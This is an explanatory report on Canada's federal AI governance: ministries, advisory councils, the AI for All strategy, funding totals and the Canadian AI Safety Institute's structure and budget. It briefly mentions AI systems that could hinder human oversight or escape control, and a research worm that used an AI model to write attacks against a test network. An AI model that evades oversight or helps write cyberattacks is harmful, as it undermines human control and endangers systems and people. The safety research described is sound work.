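# Canada's federal AI institutions and budgets, and how they shape AI safety policy

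## Which federal bodies make AI safety policy, and what can each of them do?

Canada's federal AI safety policy consists of the laws, spending programmes and internal rules that the federal government uses to try to find, measure and reduce harm from artificial intelligence. This includes existing harms, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes and automated decisions that get people's cases wrong, and possible future ones, up to people losing control of systems much more capable than today's. No single ministry is in charge of all this. Canada has had a Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, Evan Solomon, since May 2025, but other ministers and agencies hold most of the staff, money and legal powers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the lead department on AI policy, and the government's current plan is a national strategy called AI for All, which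 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026.

### How a policy becomes real in Ottawa

The cabinet, made up of the Prime Minister and his ministers, decides what the government wants to do. If that requires a new law, a minister introduces a bill, which both houses of Parliament, the House of Commons and the Senate, must pass. If an existing law already gives cabinet the power, it can issue regulations and orders without going back to Parliament, and in this role it is formally called the Governor in Council. Carney's Liberals began as a minority government and gained a majority in April 2026 through by-elections and members changing parties, according to the technology news site BetaKit. The opposition can no longer vote down an AI bill in the Commons, so if the government doesn't act on AI, that is now largely its own choice.

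The Minister of Finance presents a budget announcing what the government plans to spend. Parliament must then authorise the spending, mostly in separate votes during the year, before departments can spend the money. A funding figure can therefore refer to money announced, approved or spent, and years may pass between the announcement and the spending. Each department publishes a Departmental Plan before the fiscal year, which runs from April to March, and a Departmental Results Report afterwards on what it actually did. *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's 2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026) covers ISED's priorities and costs for three years ahead. In AI for All, the government announced $50 million to expand the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), a unit of ISED that studies and tests AI models, but did not specify a period for the funding.

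A good deal of the work happens outside government under contribution agreements, contracts in which a department funds an outside body for stated purposes and the recipient must report how it used the money. ISED funds most federally backed AI research this way, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit, and three research centres called the National AI Institutes. These are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and Toronto's Vector Institute. ISED can set conditions and decline to renew an agreement, but it does not run the laboratories.

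Ottawa also shares authority over AI with the ten provinces. Under the Constitution, the provinces run hospitals and schools and make most of the law on contracts, consumer protection, the professions and employment. Québec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own privacy laws for businesses. The federal Parliament legislates on criminal law, banking, telecommunications, defence, and interprovincial and international trade. A hospital's use of AI to decide which patient a nurse should see first is therefore mostly a provincial matter, although Ottawa licenses medical devices. This division affects AI for All because the government chose health care for the first of its large AI projects. It announced $100 million to extend VITAL, a hospital data platform, to five more provinces, but it does not run the hospitals.

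### Who holds which power

The bodies below differ in whether they can make rules, spend, test, enforce or only advise.

| Body | What it is | What it can do about AI safety | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister's Office and Privy Council Office | The Prime Minister's political staff, and the public servants who support him and cabinet | Set priorities, settle disputes between ministers, coordinate departments | They run few programmes; ministers stay responsible for policy |
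| Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation | A cabinet minister since May 2025 | Proposes policy and bills, speaks for the strategy, works through ISED's officials | He has no department of his own and no general AI law to apply |
| ISED | The department for industry, science and business | Spends on research and adoption, develops AI policy, tests models through CAISI | No general AI law lets it order a developer to submit a model |
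| Department of Finance | The department that prepares the budget and tax policy | Decides which AI measures enter the budget | Parliament has to approve the spending |
| Treasury Board Secretariat | The staff of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages government administration | Writes binding rules for departments' own use of AI | The rules do not bind private companies |
| Communications Security Establishment, with its Cyber Centre | The signals intelligence and cyber security agency, under the Minister of National Defence | Defends federal systems, analyses threats, advises companies and the public | It does not regulate AI developers |
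| Public Safety Canada | The department for national security and policing policy | Develops policy on cybercrime, extremism and critical infrastructure | It does not direct police investigations |
| Privacy Commissioner | An independent officer of Parliament | Investigates complaints and breaches involving personal data | Needs the Federal Court for a binding order against a business |
| Standards Council of Canada | A Crown corporation, that is, a company the state owns | Coordinates voluntary standards and accredits bodies that test and certify | A standard binds only where a law or contract requires it |
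| Advisory Council on AI | Outside experts attached to ISED | Advises the minister | It has no power to decide |
| National Council on AI | Thirteen people whom Carney appointed in October 2026 | Advises the Prime Minister and the government | It has no power to decide |

Almost none of these bodies can compel a private company to do something about AI. The Treasury Board's rules bind only the government itself. The Privacy Commissioner comes closest to regulating AI firms, but has authority only over personal data, which a model that helps an attacker find holes in software may not involve. The commissioner also has a heavy workload. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) cites the commissioner's 2025–26 annual report, in which complaints under the federal privacy law for businesses rose 109% in a year and breaches described in nearly 700 reports affected more than 20 million Canadians. Those figures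 cover every kind of personal data, so they reveal little about AI specifically.

Responsibility for testing and cyber defence is also split between ministers, who each answer for a different agency. On 3 December 2026, days after an attack on federal systems that the government described as AI-enabled, Solomon announced $2 million for CAISI to research cyber defence. Reporters asked whether the Communications Security Establishment needed more money too. According to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), he gave no direct answer and suggested that the Prime Minister might have more to announce. That is roughly what one would expect, since the agency answers to the defence minister and Solomon does not control its budget.

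### A minister without a department

Before Carney created the new AI post and appointed Solomon to it, AI fell largely under the industry portfolio, the radio station CJME reported that day. Solomon did not get his own ministry. Cabinet first assigned two existing departments to support him, through the Government of Canada's *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (2025), dated 13 May. Seven weeks later, it replaced that arrangement with the Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025), which left him with only the Department of Industry, the legal name of ISED.

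Under section 5 of the Government of Canada's *Salaries Act* (2018), a minister in this position may use the designated department's services and facilities and may delegate his own powers and duties to its officials. The department keeps its own minister, in this case Mélanie Joly, the Minister of Industry. She may give him certain powers under the Financial Administration Act, including those over payments, but they remain hers unless she does.

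Solomon's position is still stronger than that of some junior ministers. The Library of Parliament describes ministers of State without a ministry, who help other ministers carry out their responsibilities. Solomon has responsibilities of his own and borrows only the staff. He is also responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, which supports businesses, so he does have a spending agency, though it has no particular role in safety.

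Official documents show that the industry minister, Joly, and her department have more authority than Solomon. Solomon signed the foreword to AI for All, but the copyright belongs to the Crown as represented by the industry minister. The 2026–27 plan of the National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, has Joly's name on its title page (National Research Council Canada, 2026). The briefing notes for Solomon's appearance before a House of Commons committee in December 2025 are on the industry department's website (ISED, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research*, 2025).

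The arrangement lets the minister use ISED's existing specialists and its contracts with CIFAR and the institutes, and it avoided the time needed to organise a new ministry. But it weakens accountability and focus. After the cabinet appointments of May 2025, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complained to The Hill Times that in the previous Parliament two departments had brought forward two approaches, with two regulators, for the same problem. He asked whether such bills would now go to the AI minister or stay where they had been. A minister who relies on another department's staff has little leverage to settle such questions and has to rely on the Prime Minister to do so.

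ISED is primarily an economic department. Its *2024–25 Departmental Results Report* names "safe and responsible" AI as a key priority, alongside a competitive economy and the industrial benefits of defence purchasing. The first means it lists for achieving the AI priority is "funding innovation". The officials who advise on AI's risks work under the same senior managers as those who encourage businesses to adopt it, and no minister or department works solely on AI safety. This arrangement can be defended, since people who know the industry are well placed to see its faults.

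### The advisers

The Advisory Council on AI has existed since 2019. In October 2026 Carney added a more prominent group, the National Council on Artificial Intelligence. In *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (Karadeglija, 2026), a spokesperson for Carney's office said that the older council focuses more on technical advice to the minister, while the new one takes an "all of government" approach and Carney will help set its agenda. A council on AI and labour also met for the first time in October. Another, on AI and culture, dates from March, but Canadian Heritage named its members only on 19 November, in *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026).

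*Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) lists the thirteen members of the National Council, some of whom know AI safety well. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI systems that are safe by design. Gillian Hadfield studies the law and governance of AI. Jody Thomas was national security adviser to the previous Prime Minister. Most of the others come from business, investment and technology.

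The council's remit covers adoption, infrastructure, competitiveness, safety and the government's own use of AI. A small team in the Privy Council Office supports it, and ministers remain responsible for policy, according to Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council*. The article focuses mainly on the members' political ties. Thomas Pitfield was Carney's principal secretary and ran digital strategy for the Liberals' 2015 campaign, and Carney had appointed Patrick Pichette a month earlier to lead Digital Transformation Canada, the new body for overhauling federal digital services. Some members' institutional or financial ties to the government seem at least as relevant to the quality of the advice. Bengio's LawZero receives federal money, and Pichette runs a federal organisation. Both know the subject firsthand, but they also have a stake in what the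 government funds.

The council's position lets Bengio raise concerns about advanced AI with the Prime Minister without going through ISED. Any action still depends on cabinet.

### From the 2017 strategy to AI for All

Canada launched the world's first national AI strategy in 2017 and renewed it in 2021 (Friesen, 2026, *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*). It was a research policy, with the stated purpose of strengthening research leadership and expanding the pool of skilled people (ISED, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). CIFAR ran the first phase, from 2017 to 2022, with $125 million announced in Budget 2017. It used the money to recruit and retain leading researchers through the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and to support Amii, Mila and Vector.

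The strategy's second phase runs from 2021 to 2031 and has three pillars: commercialisation, standards, and talent and research. Only the standards pillar comes close to addressing safety, through the Standards Council. ISED lists CAISI and the Advisory Council among the government's other AI initiatives. Safety entered federal AI policy separately from the strategy, through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and through CAISI, which the government set up in late 2024.

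The rapid growth of generative AI since 2022 had forced the government to revise the strategy sooner than planned, according to Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?*. Solomon told the broadcaster that the first strategy had been "really a vertical strategy", and that in the last year it had "gone also totally horizontal". In October 2025 he opened a 30-day public consultation and named a task force of 28 people from universities, industry, think tanks and non-profits, who delivered 32 reports. More than 11,300 people and organisations answered the online consultation, the largest ISED had ever held, according to the department's *Summary of Inputs*. BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem* reports 64,600 individual responses, or about six answers per participant. BetaKit had analysed the responses that spring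 and found that concern about ethical harm was about as common as interest in economic gain.

The strategy was late despite the fast consultation. Solomon first promised it for the end of 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026. In February the government released its findings from the consultation. That spring, with the strategy still unreleased, Julien Billot, head of the federally supported industry group Scale AI, told Global News that his sector was "still waiting for the signal". Other researchers and executives said they found it hard to make long-term plans. Solomon replied that the government was "going to get it right". The six pillars first appeared in late April in the Spring Economic Update, a financial statement. In early May, six months after the consultation closed, BNN Bloomberg's *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs* (2026) reported on a strategy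 that nobody outside government had seen.

### What the strategy is for, and where safety comes in

The full text, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), has six pillars:

1. Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy: privacy and online safety laws, CAISI, standards, and a certification mark for trustworthy AI products.
2. Empowering Canadians: AI literacy, training and work placements.
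3. Powering shared prosperity: AI in small businesses and in public services.
4. Building a sovereign foundation: data centres, a public supercomputer, data and research talent under Canadian control.
5. Scaling Canadian champions: growth capital for AI companies, and the government as a customer.
6. Building partnerships and alliances: shared standards and joint projects with trusted countries.

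The government groups the first and last pillars under trust, the second and third under opportunity, and the fourth and fifth under sovereignty. The reasoning that connects these groups is that the benefits of AI come from using it, and people will not use what they think is dangerous. A country that wants the benefits therefore has to make AI safe enough to trust, so safety is a condition of innovation and "not a brake on" it.

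ISED cites an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for AI training and literacy. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Only 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the government wants 60% by 2034. ISED concludes from these figures that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints".

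Other figures fit that conclusion less well. In the same document, ISED cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of firms without AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. Better safeguards would not remove this doubt about AI's usefulness. Adoption has also been rising quickly without them. *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary of Budget 2026 by the law firm Gowling WLG, gives the budget's figures for the share of firms using AI, which rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2026. Most of that growth came before any law promised in the strategy could have had an effect. Trust may matter more for cautious firms that adopt AI later, or for uses in hiring and medicine where a mistake hurts somebody. Still, a government that values safety mainly because it helps adoption has less reason to fund it if adoption goes well anyway.

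The argument also favours some kinds of safety work over others. Labels on AI-generated content and a certification mark reassure the public directly. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack, reassure hardly anyone, because few people know about them and the results may be alarming. The strategy still says that CAISI is to track emerging risks and evaluate models, and the government says it will work with frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models, on threats to cyber and national security. But the harms ISED lists at the start of the first pillar are consequential decisions about people's lives, deepfakes, disinformation and exposed data. It comes closest to discussing the loss of human control thirty pages later, where it profiles LawZero as one of the Canadian champions and presents the problem as a research strength with commercial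 potential.

### The criticism, and the government's answer

Experts who reviewed AI for All, Canada's AI strategy, in June 2026 disagreed about much else but agreed that it needed clearer timelines and more detail, BetaKit found. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* quoted Conservatives and independent experts calling it "very short on details". Western Standard's *Conservatives, NDP criticize Carney's AI strategy* reported that Melissa Lantsman, a Conservative MP, said the promised safety and security were missing from the document, and that Avi Lewis, the leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, called it "heavy on hype, but light on the right guardrails".

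Lantsman exaggerated, since the first pillar contains ten actions on safety, security and privacy. But the complaint about timelines is most accurate for that pillar. Only one of the ten actions, funding CAISI, has a dollar amount, and none has a date. The economic goals do have dates: 250,000 jobs by 2031, a supercomputer by 2031 and business adoption of 60% by 2034. The nearest thing to a deadline for new laws was in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), which said that legislation, investments and programmes would come "over the next five years". It is also often unclear who has to act, because most of the actions begin with "Canada will" and don't name the minister responsible.

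Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raised the more basic objection in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026) that spending money is the easy part and the government had put off many of the hard choices. It had no plans for AI-specific regulation and meant to rely on updated privacy rules. Brent Arnold, a lawyer who chairs the Canadian Internet Society, similarly told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine that the government was regulating digital spaces "instead of regulating AI". In the same article, Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought the strategy gave good direction, particularly on training people. These views are compatible, because a strategy can give good direction on skills without settling what the developer of a dangerous model would have to do.

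The government has responded that a fixed plan would soon be out of date. In the strategy's conclusion, ISED writes that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate, and it commits the government to reviewing and updating the plan. That is a reasonable argument for leaving technical content open, but a weaker one for omitting who does what by when, since the government can revise those details too. Officials were just as open-ended about jobs. When reporters at the launch briefing raised a forecast that AI and automation could at first eliminate 550,000 jobs by 2030, officials neither accepted nor disputed it and said they would monitor displacement (CP24, 2026).

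In November, BetaKit's *Q&A* with Solomon reported that the government had begun to deliver on its promises of capital, computing capacity and customers. Budget 2026 included support for 500 megawatts of Canadian-controlled computing capacity and a tax incentive for investors who put their gains from one Canadian company into another. The incentive appeared in the budget five months after AI for All asked the Department of Finance to explore such a measure. It was one of the few actions in AI for All with both a responsible department and a deadline, which was Budget 2026.

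## How much federal money goes to AI safety, and how is it counted?

The government has promised CAISI $100 million since 2024. Budget 2024 included $50 million over five years, and AI for All added $50 million without specifying a period. Each amount was about 2% of its package. CAISI's money is the easiest federal AI safety funding to identify, but other sums could also be counted. Nearly all the available figures are announcements, which can differ considerably from what departments later spend.

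### How to read a federal figure

Ministers often announce the same money more than once, so anyone adding up press releases would count some of it twice. In AI for All, the government pledged $500 million to the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which helps businesses adopt and sell AI. Later in 2026, Solomon announced the same $500 million again, this time over five years, BetaKit reported.

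A single figure can also combine new money with old. Budget 2025 proposed $925.6 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure. According to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in the Commons, this included $800 million that the government had already set aside. The new part was $125.6 million, or 14%. The older money probably came from the 2024 compute plan, which included a $705 million supercomputer and a $95 million secure computing facility, a total of $800 million. The same budget gave $4.5 million a year to Statistics Canada's programme for measuring AI, all from the department's existing resources.

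The period that a budget figure covers matters just as much. CAISI's first $50 million averages $10 million a year. The $1 billion in Budget 2025 for recruiting international researchers, which ISED lists among its supports for research, is twenty times as large but covers 13 years, so it averages about $77 million a year. Budget 2026 adds $1 billion to a fund for large industrial projects, including AI projects, but the six years of funding don't begin until 2028–29.

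The Estimates, the documents in which the government asks Parliament for money, group each department's planned spending into large blocks, such as operating costs or grants and contributions, and CAISI has no block of its own. The Public Accounts, published after the fiscal year ends, record what departments spent. An announced figure is closer to an upper limit than to a measure of activity, since a department may start late, spend less than planned or move money to a later year.

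Types of funding also differ in what the government gets in return. The government does not get a grant or contribution back unless the recipient breaks the conditions. A loan should be repaid with interest, so its cost to taxpayers comes mainly from defaults. With equity, the government buys part of a company and can later sell its shares at a profit or a loss. AI for All uses all of these. Its LIFT programme offers businesses $500 million in financing through the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada, while the new $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund may buy shares in AI companies. The Logic described the fund as a change for Ottawa, which has typically given grants or loan-like financing.

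Finally, the accounting method can change the figure for a given year. Cash accounting counts a purchase when the government pays for it, while accrual accounting spreads the cost of a durable asset, such as a supercomputer, over the years of its use. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), the part of Budget 2026 that covers both defence and AI safety, gives its largest defence sums on a cash basis. Comparing those sums with accrual figures for computing equipment would be misleading.

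### One commitment, from announcement to recipients

The AI Compute Access Fund shows how long these stages can take. It helps Canadian companies pay for compute, the computing capacity to train and run AI models. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024) reports that the government announced $2 billion for AI computing on 7 April 2024, shortly before that year's budget. The fund's share was up to $300 million. The government launched the wider compute strategy in December 2024.

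On 12 May 2026, 25 months after first announcing the fund, the government announced the first recipients, 44 projects by small and medium-sized businesses that will share $66 million. That is 22% of the fund, or an average of $1.5 million per project. About three weeks later, in AI for All, the government promised the fund another $700 million, which brought the announced total to $1 billion, about fifteen times what it had allocated.

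The $66 million is the amount for which the government has chosen recipients, not the amount it has paid them. Under a contribution agreement, a department usually pays as the recipient incurs eligible costs. Companies need time to apply and officials need time to compare projects, so the delay doesn't show that the programme is failing. But the $1 billion is what the government intends to spend, and it doesn't measure how much computing Canadian firms have received.

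CAISI started faster. The government announced its first $50 million in the same week of April 2024 and launched the institute that November.

### The main packages

The sums below are announcements, and some include money from earlier packages.

| Package | Amount and period | What the money is for | Part labelled as AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research strategy: Budgets 2017 and 2021, with additions in late 2024 | About $742 million; the second phase runs to 2031 | Researchers, the National AI Institutes, commercialisation, standards | No separate sum |
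| Budget 2024 | $2.4 billion; periods differ by programme | $2 billion for compute, $350 million for adoption and workers, $50 million for safety | $50 million over five years for CAISI |
| Budget 2025, public compute | $925.6 million over five years, of which $125.6 million was new | Large-scale public computing infrastructure | No separate sum |
| AI for All, June 2026 | $2.7 billion; five years for the regional initiative, no period for most other items | Compute, adoption, company growth, health, skills | $50 million for CAISI |
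| Budget 2026 | No single AI total | Compute guarantees, a digital safety regulator, AI in cities, plus earlier promises to Cohere and LawZero | See the wider count below |

ISED gives only a combined figure of $742 million for the research strategy. The 2017 budget provided $125 million. In late 2024 the government added $150 million over three years for the Global Innovation Clusters, industry groups that help turn research into products, and $24 million over two years for the institutes. If the $742 million includes both additions, Budget 2021 accounts for about $443 million (742 − 125 − 150 − 24).

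Compute received 83% of the 2024 package ($2 billion of $2.4 billion). This consisted of $700 million to attract private data centres, the $300 million access fund and up to $1 billion for public infrastructure. Another $350 million, or 15%, went to adoption and to workers affected by AI, and safety received 2%.

Budget 2026 is harder to add up. The government may secure the promised 500 megawatts of computing capacity by acting as a customer or guarantor for data centres, but Solomon told BetaKit that it had not yet chosen the exact instruments. As a customer, it could buy capacity and resell it to Canadian firms. A guarantee might cost nothing if the data centre finds enough customers, or a great deal if it doesn't, so the cost can't be calculated from the number of megawatts.

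### How large is AI for All?

Published totals for the strategy include "at least $2 billion", $2.3 billion, $2.86 billion and the government's own total of $2.7 billion. Gowling WLG cites page 271 of Budget 2026 for the government's total and calls it an "initial investment".

The other totals mostly reflect different choices about what to include. The strategy's ten new sums other than LIFT total $2.36 billion. This fits the figures in the titles of BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* and CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. Adding the $500 million of LIFT financing gives $2.86 billion, the figure for new money in *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (iPhone in Canada, 2026). That article also gives a total of $6.6 billion including existing funds. The 2024 compute money and $1.75 billion in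 venture capital commitments from Budget 2025 would account for almost exactly the difference.

The remaining gap of $340 million between $2.36 billion and $2.7 billion probably comes from actions that had no dollar figure in June. The government has since given figures for some of them. Budget 2026 refers to $162 million over five years for work placements through Mitacs, a non-profit that places students and researchers with businesses. *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reports $13 million for free AI courses, which the strategy had promised without giving a figure. That leaves $165 million, which could cover other promises without figures, such as more research chairs and AI agents for students. This reconstruction is a guess, but it shows that the totals can be consistent.

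Only the $2.36 billion can be divided by purpose from the strategy itself:

| Purpose | Sums in AI for All | Share of $2.36 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $700 million for the Compute Access Fund | 29.7% |
| Company growth | $500 million for the Tech Growth Fund + $130 million for commercialisation at the institutes = $630 million | 26.7% |
| Adoption | $500 million for the regional initiative | 21.2% |
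| Health | $200 million for the first AI mission + $100 million for a health data space + $100 million for VITAL = $400 million | 16.9% |
| Skills and culture | $30 million for youth digital skills + $50 million for creators = $80 million | 3.4% |
| Safety | $50 million for CAISI | 2.1% |
| Research | More research chairs, without a sum | Not known |

Some of these categories overlap. For example, the regional initiative also helps AI companies sell their products, so part of it could count as company growth. The published figures are incomplete for research, since the government plans to increase the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200 researchers, which will cost money.

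The $700 million for compute in the table helps companies buy computing time. It does not build a public data centre, so it is compatible with CFJC Today's report that the strategy contained no new funding for compute infrastructure and relied on the $2 billion announced earlier. It is also separate from the $700 million that the 2024 package set aside to attract private data centres.

### What counts as safety money

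CAISI's $50 million is a small share of the money whichever total is used. It is 2.1% of the sums named in the strategy and 1.9% of the government's $2.7 billion total. Including LIFT lowers the share to 1.7%, and using the $6.6 billion total lowers it to 0.8%.

A broader definition of safety changes the result more. In September 2026 the government announced $150 million for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, alongside €100 million from Germany. Canada's contribution is three times CAISI's new money. Budget 2026 also proposes $176.3 million over five years for a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would oversee proposed laws on social media, AI chatbots and personal data. That averages about $35 million a year, more than three times the yearly average for CAISI's first commitment. Another $6.2 million over four years would pay for Canada's participation in the Global Partnership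 on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum that Canada and France founded.

All of this fits a definition of AI safety that includes present harms as well as loss of control. But much of the commission's work would concern social media posts or data breaches that don't involve AI, so counting its whole budget gives an upper estimate.

Adding the following sums gives a common total of $7,258 million, if none of them overlap: the 2024 package ($2,400 million), the new part of Budget 2025's compute money ($125.6 million), AI for All ($2,700 million), Cohere ($1,600 million), LawZero ($150 million), the commission ($176.3 million), the international partnership ($6.2 million), and $100 million over three years for AI and electronic permits in cities, which BetaKit lists among the AI measures in Budget 2026.

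| What counts as safety | Announced federal money | Share of $7,258 million |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, both commitments | $100 million | 1.4% |
| CAISI and LawZero | $250 million | 3.4% |
| CAISI, LawZero, the commission and the international partnership | $432.5 million | 6.0% |

If the total excludes the Cohere investment, the shares rise to 1.8%, 4.4% and 7.6%. These figures combine different periods and different kinds of funding, so they give only a rough idea of the government's priorities.

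These figures also leave out safety work that has no separate budget line. A university researcher with a general federal grant may study how to make models more reliable. The Communications Security Establishment defends federal systems against attacks that increasingly involve AI, but its cyber defence budget covers all kinds of attack. The Standards Council works on AI testing and certification, and the government has promised to renew that programme but has not said how much it will spend.

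*Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy* (Manjengwa, 2026), an article for the Public Policy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of an experimental computer worm built by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The worm used a freely available AI model to study each target and write an attack for it, and within a week it had compromised nearly three quarters of the researchers' test network. This is safety research by any reasonable definition, and Vector receives federal money, but CAISI's $100 million would include the work only if CAISI had funded it. Total federal spending on AI safety is therefore larger than CAISI's budget, but working out how much larger would require going through the grants one by one.

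### The Cohere investment

The government has agreed to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models for businesses and governments. The maximum is 16 times the total it has promised CAISI, and 32 times the $50 million in AI for All. The investment is meant to strengthen Canada's domestic AI capabilities and support at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs by 2030.

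The comparison exaggerates the difference in cost, because CAISI spends its money, while the government will own part of Cohere and might eventually sell its shares for more than it paid. Counting only interest, the investment would still cost $48 million a year if the government borrowed the full amount at an assumed 3%, nearly five times CAISI's original average of $10 million a year. If Cohere failed, taxpayers could lose the whole investment.

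BetaKit reported that the government does not intend to publish the terms. This is a safety problem as well as a financial one, because outsiders can't tell how much influence the government has over the company's decisions or whether it asked for anything on safety in return, such as a right for CAISI to test Cohere's models before release. A government that owns part of an AI developer also has a financial reason to go easy on it. Publishing the terms would at least let Parliament judge how strong that reason is.

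### The comparison with Britain

Manjengwa argues that Canada spends too little, partly by comparing it with Britain, which launched its AI safety institute with £100 million, or about $170 million. She calls this more than three times what AI for All commits. That is correct (170 ÷ 50 = 3.4), but the comparison leaves out CAISI's first $50 million. Britain's figure is 1.7 times Canada's full $100 million. Britain also has about 69 million people to Canada's 42 million, so the two commitments are almost equal per resident, at about $2.46 in Britain and $2.38 in Canada.

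That still does not show that the two countries make the same effort. Britain's £100 million was a starting sum, while Canada reached its $100 million in two steps over more than two years and will spend it over several more. Current annual budgets would be a much better basis for comparison, and neither a starting sum nor a commitment with no stated period can replace them.

If CAISI's second $50 million also covers five years, as the first did, CAISI would have about $20 million a year while the two commitments overlap. To match that annual amount, Britain's launch money would have had to last eight and a half years, or about five years to match it per resident. Launch money rarely lasts that long, so Britain probably put more into its institute each year, even after adjusting for population. Manjengwa's conclusion may well be right, although her comparison does not establish it.

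### Is the share too small?

Manjengwa's stronger argument is that companies have less reason to fund safety than data centres, start-ups and training. They can make money from those three, so they have reasons to fund them without the government. A lower risk of losing control of AI systems is what economists call a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so it is hard to charge for and private companies provide too little of it. If that is right, public money should lean towards safety, but the federal packages lean heavily the other way. Manjengwa leads AI education at Mila, which receives money under the strategy, but more safety funding would not necessarily benefit her own programme.

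AI developers pay for some safety research, since a model that leaks customers' data or gives dangerous advice is bad for business. They have less reason to fund tests that might delay their own products, or to publish alarming results, so independent public testing adds the most in those areas.

The government can reply that markets also fail to supply some other things it funds. Solomon says large companies buy up so much computing capacity that smaller firms struggle to find any. In the strategy, ISED argues that Canada needs computing infrastructure that a foreign government cannot restrict or withdraw, and people who can build advanced models and evaluate their safety. Domestic capacity could help with safety because researchers cannot test a large model thoroughly without enough compute, and Canadian authorities have more power over a developer based in Canada than over one abroad.

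But this depends on who gets the money and what they do with it. The 44 projects supported by the Compute Access Fund are in industries such as health care, energy and finance, and subsidizing a company's computing costs does not make its product safer. The planned public supercomputer would help more if safety researchers received time on it. Canadian ownership protects against a foreign supplier cutting off access, but running a dangerous model in a Canadian data centre does not make it less dangerous.

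Adoption can also prevent harm directly. The strategy describes CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. A study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* found 26% fewer unexpected deaths on the ward after the hospital introduced it. This is a good reason to fund medical AI, but not to count that funding as AI safety, because the system reduces harm from illness and somebody still has to check that its warnings are reliable. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute for Public Policy told CFA that the strategy seemed "mostly interested in adoption, and then worrying about the tough stuff later".

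The share of federal AI spending that goes to safety doesn't show how much safety funding Canada needs. Testing models costs far less than building data centres, so a small share might be enough, and cancelling a data centre would raise the share without funding any more tests. A better estimate would start from how many models CAISI should test, how often, and what staff and computing that would take. AI for All doesn't specify how many evaluations CAISI should run or estimate what they would cost.

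## What does the Canadian AI Safety Institute do, and how independent is it?

CAISI pays for research on AI safety, tests AI models together with similar institutes abroad, and advises the federal government. Most of the researchers it relies on work for organisations other than ISED, its host department. It has published advice on how to report test results, but it has apparently not published a test of its own on a named model. It has no known power to make a company hand over a model or information, so its access before a release depends on what companies agree to share.

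### An office with its researchers elsewhere

The Canadian AI Safety Institute says on its website that its goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced AI systems. The risks it names include AI-generated content used for fraud or impersonation, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". The last of these covers the loss of human control more directly than the safety pillar of AI for All does.

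The government described CAISI's three parts at the launch, in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024):

- An office inside ISED oversees the research agenda, coordinates policy and works with other countries' institutes.
- CIFAR runs a research stream under a contribution agreement. It funds Canadian and foreign experts, who largely choose their own questions.
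- The National Research Council (NRC) carries out projects that the government chooses, under a memorandum of understanding with ISED.

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what each side intends to do, usually without legal force. Two parts of the same government can rely on one, but CIFAR needs a contract because it is an outside body.

If Solomon wanted a particular model tested, the request would naturally go to the NRC's stream, which also handles CAISI's joint tests with other countries. By late 2025 that stream had begun 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and autonomous AI agents, according to ISED. CIFAR had funded ten small projects and two longer collaborations.

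### How far the money goes

*Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that CIFAR would receive $27 million of the first $50 million. Part of CIFAR's share helps Amii, Mila and Vector hire scientists to work on safety. The remaining $23 million is for the office and the NRC's projects. If CIFAR's share covers the same five years as the full $50 million, it averages $5.4 million a year, and the rest averages $4.6 million.

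That $4.6 million has to pay for policy staff, international work and the government's own testing. Even if the office cost nothing, the 13 projects could have averaged at most about $1.8 million each over five years ($23 million ÷ 13), with nothing left for new ones. Under its first budget, CAISI was therefore more a funder of research than a testing laboratory.

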